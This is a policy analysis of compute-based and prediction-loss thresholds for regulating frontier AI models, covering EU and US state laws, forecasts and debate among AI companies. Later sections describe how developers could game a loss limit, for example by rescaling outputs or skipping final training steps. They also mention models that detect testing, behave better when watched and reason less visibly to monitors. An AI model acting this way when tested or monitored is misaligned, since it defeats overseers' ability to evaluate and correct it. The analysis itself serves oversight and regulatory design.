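| Training a reward model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Counted |
| Failed runs and discarded branches | Excluded if only people learn from them | Not mentioned | Excluded | Counted |
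| Recomputed intermediate results | Excluded | Not mentioned | In the hardware estimate only | Counted |
| Fine-tuning purely for safety | Counted | Counted | Counted | Excluded |

Differences between counting rules can decide whether a law applies. A developer might train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Recomputation adds 2.4 × 10^24, private synthetic data 2 × 10^24, failed runs another 2 × 10^24, and fine-tuning for capability 0.6 × 10^24. The EU guidelines give 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold of 10^25. The JRC framework gives 7.8 × 10^24 by the parameter method, or 8.9 × 10^24 after averaging with a hardware count that includes the recomputation. The principles of Casper and colleagues give 1.42 × 10^25. With an itemised report, a regulator could at least recalculate the total whenever the counting rule changed.

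## Same capability from less counted compute, and how legal definitions respond

A regulator could not determine how capable a model is from even a perfect count of its training operations. Rewriting the finished model does not change that count, but two developers can use very different amounts of compute to train about equally capable models. Better algorithms, training on a stronger model's outputs, reusing existing models and doing extra computation when a model is used all weaken the link between training compute and capability.

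### Algorithmic efficiency

Better network architectures, cleaner data and better training settings keep reducing the number of training operations needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that this number falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

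An estimate like this needs a common scale for models of different ages. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can't supply one, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combine many benchmarks. Their statistical framework scores each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The framework makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or compute, so researchers can then use the scores to study how much compute models of different dates needed to reach the same capability.

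If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months. The American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the European one of 10^25, so a fall of that size covers the difference between them. If the true rate is only threefold a year, the same fall takes 25 months, which is still short compared with the life of most statutes.

### Effective compute

One way to allow for better algorithms is to count effective compute, which multiplies the operations by an efficiency factor:

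effective compute = k × C, where k = C_ref / C.

C is the number of operations the developer used, and C_ref is the number that a fixed reference method would need to reach the same performance. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations by a method six times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The factor depends on the reference model. A mixture-of-experts model might have a factor of 4 relative to a dense model, but it has a factor of 1 relative to another mixture of experts trained in the same way. The factor also depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixtures of experts are only 1.1 times as efficient as dense models at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

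A little algebra shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the error of the reference method falls as A × C^(−α) and the error of the new method as B × C^(−β). The factor k is the number that makes the two errors equal when the reference method gets k times as many operations:

A × (kC)^(−α) = B × C^(−β), and therefore k = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

If the exponents are equal, k is the same at every scale. Davidson's numbers correspond to β/α = 1.11, so an exponent only 11 per cent larger raises the factor from 1.1 to 4 over that range. At 10^26 operations it would be 5.2. An agency that measured the factor in small experiments would get it badly wrong for large models. Measuring it directly at 10^26 would mean paying for a training run of that size with an outdated method.

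The factor also depends on the task used to measure it. If a developer adds a lot of code to the training data, the factor might be 8 for programming and 1.5 for translation. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then have an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^26 for programming and 3 × 10^25 for translation, which are on opposite sides of the American threshold. For some tasks the factor may not exist, because no amount of compute would bring the reference method to the new model's performance.

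The number of operations the developer used cancels out of the definition, since k × C equals C_ref. Effective compute is therefore a measure of performance expressed in operations, and a law that used it would in effect contain a capability test. California came close to enacting such a law. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that amount in 2024. The bill set the reference year but did not specify the task on which to compare the models.

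### Distilled and reused models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model can learn from the worked answers of a larger "teacher", or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that came next in a human text. A count of the student's training operations leaves out the computation already used to train the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters took 10^26 operations to train. Generating 1 trillion tokens with it takes 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^24 operations. Training a student with 50 billion active parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23. Together, the two steps use 1.3 per cent as many operations as the teacher's training. The student would probably be worse than the teacher in many ways, but it could be far more capable than a model trained with the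 same 1.3 × 10^24 operations on ordinary text. Under the EU's guidelines, both steps count if the generated text is private, but under SB 53 apparently only the student's 3 × 10^23 operations do.

Developers can also build on the weights of an existing model. The Center for Data Innovation lists sparse upcycling, which copies layers of a dense model to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and then trains the result further. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a compute threshold. Three involve reuse: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, taking components from existing models, and expanding a model.

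Reusing models complicates a law that assigns duties to a single developer. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues its training with 2 × 10^25 more, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Yet apparently neither company is a frontier developer under California's definitions, because neither exceeded 10^26 on its own. The second company would also fall below the EU's one-third test for modified models, but the first company's model is already far above the EU threshold.

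### Computation at the time of use

A finished model often does better if it works longer on each answer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts from which a program selects the best. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92.

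With 100 billion active parameters and 20,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts take about 2 × 10^17 operations. A training run of 10^25 operations is 50 million times as large. A single user can therefore greatly improve the result on one hard problem with very little compute, though the gain is smaller when the answers are hard to check.

Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it compensates with repeated sampling or deeper reasoning. Neither the European threshold nor President Biden's revoked one counts computation done when the model is used.

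Adding this computation to the training total would not work well, because the amount depends on the customer and the task, and most of it happens after the law has classified the model. This computation also complicates capability tests. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the most computation per task they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. A regulator who tests the second kind with a modest amount of computation learns little about what it can do with a hundred times more.

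### Anthropic's disclosure

The best evidence on how far training compute and capability have diverged comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress and adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

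The statement does not give totals for individual models, and since it covers only "most" of them, the strongest ones could be above the line. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports a later clarification on Twitter that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 and that several versions of the smaller Opus did not. Nesov also suggests that one Opus version may have learned partly from a Mythos model. If so, that version could be above or below the line depending on whether the teacher's compute is counted.

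The state laws would treat models below 10^26 as ordinary foundation models, however capable they are. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if one of its models was above that threshold, but duties attached to a particular frontier model would presumably not apply to the others. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it may well cover models that the American one misses.

Kaplan's remark about outside estimates also applies to the research on algorithmic progress. If analysts have overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than their figures imply, and sixfold a year could be too low.

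The same LessWrong discussion also covered treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for such treaties, because unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26. Both inputs are guesses, but Nesov is right that frequent sub-threshold models do not by themselves show that the most dangerous capabilities need little compute.

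### Forecasts of how many models each threshold covers

More models exceed a given compute threshold as training budgets grow, even though better algorithms let some capable models stay below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run, then assumes that the sizes of other models relative to it follow the pattern seen since 2010. The median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030 and that the number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year.

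| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

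A law could cover more models than Epoch AI counts. Epoch AI's projections include only models that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise notable, and they count a base model and its later versions, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model. The restriction to notable models matters most far below the frontier. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable.

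There seems to be no public tally for 2026 that would allow a proper check of these forecasts. The median projection has about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, so about 20 should have passed 10^26 during 2026. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is too many, because Anthropic is one of the most active developers and released mostly smaller models. Other companies could have made up the difference, though. Even an up-to-date tally would be doubtful where it relied on outside estimates like those Kaplan says have been too high for Claude.

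### Legal responses

Legislators have tried to deal with most of these problems, usually one at a time.

| Problem | Response | Examples | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training adds capability | Count fine-tuning | SB 53; EU guidelines | Several companies can each add a little |
| A small model learns from a large one | Cover distilled models | New York's original RAISE Act | Hard to prove what a model learned from |
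| A fixed threshold catches more small companies over time | Add a revenue or spending test | $500 million revenue in three states; SB 1047's cost floor | A small company can build a dangerous model |
| Capable models need less compute | Set a lower threshold | EU's 10^25 | Covers more models of little concern |
| Any number goes out of date | Revise it periodically | European Commission; California's annual review | Revision may come late |
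| Compute misjudges individual models | Test capabilities after a compute filter | EU rebuttal and designation | Results come only after training |
| Users add computation | None in the thresholds above | | |

New York's clause on distilled models, which the March 2026 amendments removed, applied if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. It addressed a real problem but would have been hard to apply. Text written by AI models is all over the internet, so nearly every new model learns something from older ones, and a statute would have to define how much of this learning makes a model "distilled".

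Spending tests have a different flaw because the price of an operation changes. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and is above a $100 million floor. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $70 million and falls below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, published by the research group LawAI, explains how a spending test changed SB 1047. The capability clause of May 2024 was an alternative to the compute threshold and could only widen the law. It was replaced by a cost floor, an additional condition that could only narrow the law. An agency could have adjusted the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the floor.

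Some bills base their thresholds on spending alone. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A spending threshold avoids questions about how to count operations, but raises similar ones about what counts as spending on a model.

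Revenue tests protect small companies from paperwork and are easy to check. But they measure the company rather than the model. SB 53 addresses harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a start-up with a strong model and few customers could cause them as easily as a large company could.

Regulators can also set a lower threshold for one kind of model. President Biden's executive order set the limit for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. A lower limit makes sense where a narrow model could be dangerous at a size that would be harmless in a chatbot.

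Controls on computation at the time of use will most likely apply to services instead of models. Ansari reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already operate. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and they are much less effective for open-weight models on private hardware.

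### Which way a threshold should move

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but whether to lower or raise it depends on which models the law is meant to cover. A threshold meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover the most advanced models of the day should rise as training runs grow.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Starting from 10^26, three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains would lower the threshold to about 5 × 10^23, while three years of 4.6-fold annual growth in the largest training run would raise it to about 10^28. These figures differ by more than four orders of magnitude, so no single threshold can serve both aims for long.

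California's statute is closer to the second, because it requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep "frontier model" applying to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The EU combines both. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the compute threshold, and these would normally be a reason to lower it.

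A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. A law covering models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would apply to about 11 notable models in 2030 in Epoch AI's median scenario (3 in the conservative one and 56 in the aggressive one). Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year for a similar rule through 2028. But a developer could not be sure whether the law covered its model without knowing the size of its competitors' largest run, and one enormous run would exempt every other developer. A model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 would also stop being covered within a few years, even though its capabilities had not changed.

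LawAI describes a version of this in which the law deliberately stops covering models over time. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a licence to make any "new" chemical, meaning one not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A law could likewise define frontier models as those whose capabilities regulators do not yet understand, and drop each one once they do. In practice, regulators would probably have to fall back on compute or a similar measure as a proxy for unfamiliarity.

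### Statute or agency

A legislature can write the threshold into the statute or let an agency set it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a threshold in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency has more technical expertise and can usually act faster. Many laws use both, with a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in a regulation.

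The American controls on supercomputers set their limit in theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon exceeded it, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Later the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The agency needed permission to replace the unit as well as to adjust the number.

American agencies can also be slow. They must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days, which can take several months to several years in all. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. Congress can shorten these steps or set a deadline, and agencies can sometimes skip steps for good cause. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the normal waiting period for its October 2023 chip rule.

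Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a vague statute. LawAI gives the example of "small electric motor", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and a court upheld the definition because it was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts decide for themselves which reading is best. An agency that revised the meaning of "frontier model" without explicit authority would therefore risk losing a legal challenge. Authority to update a compute figure might not allow an agency to add a different measure, such as a capability test.

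The European Commission has explicit authority to amend its threshold by a delegated act. California's Department of Technology can only send yearly recommendations to the legislature, as *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* records, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align its recommendations with federal legal definitions, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A federal threshold would therefore influence California's even if Congress left the state law in force.

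### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can check it, and that it is relatively hard to lower without losing capability. They consider it a crude proxy for risk, so they would use it to trigger scrutiny and not to decide what safeguards a model needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

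LawAI similarly warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on several layers of proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. But capabilities are harder to measure than compute and usually cannot be measured until training is over, so it would be difficult to regulate training with a law based on capabilities alone.

According to Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute does not always bring more risk. She considers the thresholds shortsighted, partly because they ignore what happens after training. Anthropic's disclosure supports her claim about stability but gives less support to her claim about monotonicity, since more compute still tends to produce a more capable model when the methods and data are the same.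 Kaplan wants limits based on several measures of the finished system, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. The step after a filter can clear a harmless model that was selected, but it never examines a model that the filter missed. Hooker's objection therefore has more force against the American state definitions than against the EU's, which let the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

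The Center for Data Innovation argues that a definition covering too many models burdens developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk, and that one covering too few defeats the purpose of the law. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and to update it regularly. Such a definition would follow the law's purpose more closely than a count of operations. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay small, which conflicts with a capability-based definition if many developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time.

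That conflict is central to a dispute over a federal bill. In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). By October the company was circulating a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft's threshold for frontier models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure.

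David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised that threshold on 17 October. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as drafted "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). On 30 November he added that the costs would fall most heavily on small developers and so favour the large laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* compares the 10^25 threshold with the roughly 10^27 operations it associates with leading models.

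Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach well beyond the largest companies. At the prices assumed above, that much compute costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, and 103 to 306 models are forecast to exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. But his figure of 10^27 fits poorly with Anthropic's disclosure. If most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26, a threshold of 10^26 would miss models from a leading developer, and one near 10^27 would miss more. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, 10^25 operations could also produce in about two and a half years what 10^27 produces now.

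A revenue test, which the state laws use for their heaviest duties, would meet much of Sacks's objection without raising the compute threshold. It would not satisfy someone who worries mainly about what a model can do, because a start-up that trained a dangerous model for $14 million would be exempt from those duties.

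## Prediction loss as a limit

A better training method can improve a model without changing the number of training operations. Prediction loss, the average penalty for wrong guesses about the next piece of text, falls whenever the model gets better at predicting, whatever the cause. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared basis for limits on AI development. He proposed a norm among companies, and none of the laws and bills described above uses prediction loss.

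### From probabilities to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 3.0 for 5 per cent. The loss is the average penalty over a test text that was not in the training data:

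loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p_t,

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the tokens before it. The unit is the nat. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are other names for the same quantity. Perplexity itself is e^loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Pretraining loss is the loss of the base model, the copy that a developer saves at the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning and other later training change the model's predicted probabilities, so the finished model would have a different loss on the same text.

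*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent, following a theorem of Claude Shannon's. A suitable code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte passage is 200 nats, or 289 bits, anyone who has the model can store the passage in about 36 bytes.

### Tokens, bytes and test texts

Loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so rewriting the weights without changing those probabilities doesn't change the loss. This holds in any architecture, whether the rewrite rescales weights, factorises matrices, changes the free matrix in attention or stores parameters as cubes. Unlike measuring circuit size, measuring loss also doesn't require searching for a smallest version.

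The average loss per token depends on the tokeniser. A 1,000-byte passage with a total loss of 200 nats averages 0.8 nats per token when split into 250 tokens and 0.5 when split into 400. The average per byte is 0.2 nats in both cases.

David Manheim raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), on the day the proposal appeared. Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is not hard, but that does not answer Manheim's other complaint, that a rival should not have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting before it is fair.

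The problem may affect OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that these figures are not corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Prediction loss also depends on the choice of test text, and no simple correction exists for this. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it is better at anything else. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used ten benchmarks instead of loss on one fixed text to compare models trained on datasets from different years.

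The effect may be modest for broad mixtures of text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous) and found that the results correlated strongly. Results on individual datasets within the mixtures sometimes agreed less closely.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026, even though they show competitors where the company stands. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and says an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November.

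Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones. In the same range, current ways of checking a model's alignment should become less reliable, and models should more often recognise that they are being tested. Many of these checks involve reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

The post proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. The post does not give a value for the first limit.

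Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises broad ability in one figure and does not saturate as single benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky.

### The acceleration in 2026

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

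The difference greatly affects how soon a developer would reach any limit. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, the same reductions would take about 17 and 28 months.

The faster rate is uncertain because it rests on only a few models, and 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up at anywhere from fourfold to tenfold. METR also found no comparable speed-up in a broad index of capability, so a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

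Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described that model in similar terms. gw does not claim to have proved this, but faults METR for leaving it out. If it is correct, the steep part of the curve is partly a one-off, and extending it would predict too early a date for OpenAI to reach 0.70.

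Prediction loss can stay nearly flat while models improve. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

### Different capabilities at the same loss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds.

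The evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmarks with the kind of statistical framework that Ho and colleagues developed. The framework assumes that

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. With an invented benchmark of difficulty 140 and a_b = 0.1, a model with a capability of 127 would score 21 per cent and one with 149 would score 71 per cent. The units are arbitrary, as with IQ, so a gain of ten points at 130 need not mean the same as a gain of ten points at 170.

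These are some of the figures that 机器之心 gives from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
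| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each uses its own test data and units. The scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

Even so, the pattern within each company is clear. A limit at 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, so a limit on loss would rarely catch a weak model by mistake, but it would miss models whose strength comes from later training.

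Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first objection with different evidence. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived, bringing heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, while OpenAI's prediction loss was nearly flat.

Ivanov estimated how fast models could still improve under a limit on loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokeniser. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the rate of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Ivanov says this is far from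 certain.

This estimate could well understate what is possible without better pretraining. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which it released only 11 months apart, at almost the same loss. All the models in Ivanov's sample were already reasoning models, so the sample leaves out that jump. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would also put more effort into finding the next such jump.

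### Raising the loss deliberately

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no drawback. Pretraining normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which let the parameters settle and reduce the loss. A developer could measure the loss before taking these steps and take them later. Other methods include adding a second training objective, replacing the original objective, and letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. None of these methods has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

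There is an even easier method, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens 100 times, is right 80 times, and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its loss is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61 = 0.93.

A second model is right only 70 times but gives its choice a probability of 0.7. Its loss is 0.61, lower than that of the more accurate first model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off and proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always give the more accurate one.

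A developer could raise a model's loss without retraining it by rescaling the final layer and having the surrounding software reverse the change, as with the path norm. If the first model gave its choices a probability of 0.8, its loss was 0.50. Multiplying the scores from its final layer by 3.3 raises the probability to 0.99 and the loss to 0.93. An auditor could counter this particular trick by trying different multipliers and recording the lowest loss.

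Ivanov notes in a footnote that if a developer made it impossible for a model to write the letter Z, the model's perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was otherwise. A milder version would be enough to evade a limit. If a model with a loss of 0.68 gave one token in a thousand a probability of 10^-13, its average loss would rise to about 0.71. An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would notice, but a developer could spread the increase over more tokens.

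Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to the same post, thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the capabilities that matter. Both have a point, because lowering the loss on truly unseen text requires a model that predicts better, while anyone can raise it. Loss is an unusually reliable measure when companies publish it to show progress, because they want it to be low, but under a legal limit they would want it to be high.

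A capability index is less exposed to this incentive because customers pay for models that score well on useful tasks, not for a low pretraining loss. To get a lower score, a developer has to sell a worse product or give the auditor a different model from the one it uses. Kaplan expects audits to catch such a substitution more easily.

One possible remedy is to define a model's loss as the lowest an auditor can reach with a small, fixed amount of further training. This training would complete an unfinished settling phase and teach the model to write Z again. The auditor would need access to the weights, and the limit would have to be based on losses measured the same way, since the further training would lower honest developers' losses too.

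### More reinforcement learning

Manheim and Stein-Perlman both consider a limit on pretraining alone insufficient because it leaves later training unrestricted. Kaplan's third objection is that such a limit could make models more dangerous, because developers would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

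Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments that set tasks and reward good results. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can strengthen bad behaviour, and Anthropic links some recent incidents to flawed environments. Kaplan also compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

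Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. But there is evidence for OpenAI's opposite worry about strong base models. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors also improve.

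Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training (using an index such as the ECI), the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

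Any limit on finished models still allows research to continue. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman makes a similar point about all limits on capability and prefers caps on compute or a delay before new models go into use.

### Loss as a legal threshold

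Loss is largely invariant, provided that a statute fixes the test text, measures loss per byte instead of per token, and lets the auditor adjust the scale of the scores. The statute would also have to specify which copy of the model to test. Companies seldom release their base models, so an auditor would need evidence that the copy it received is the one the developer used to make the product.

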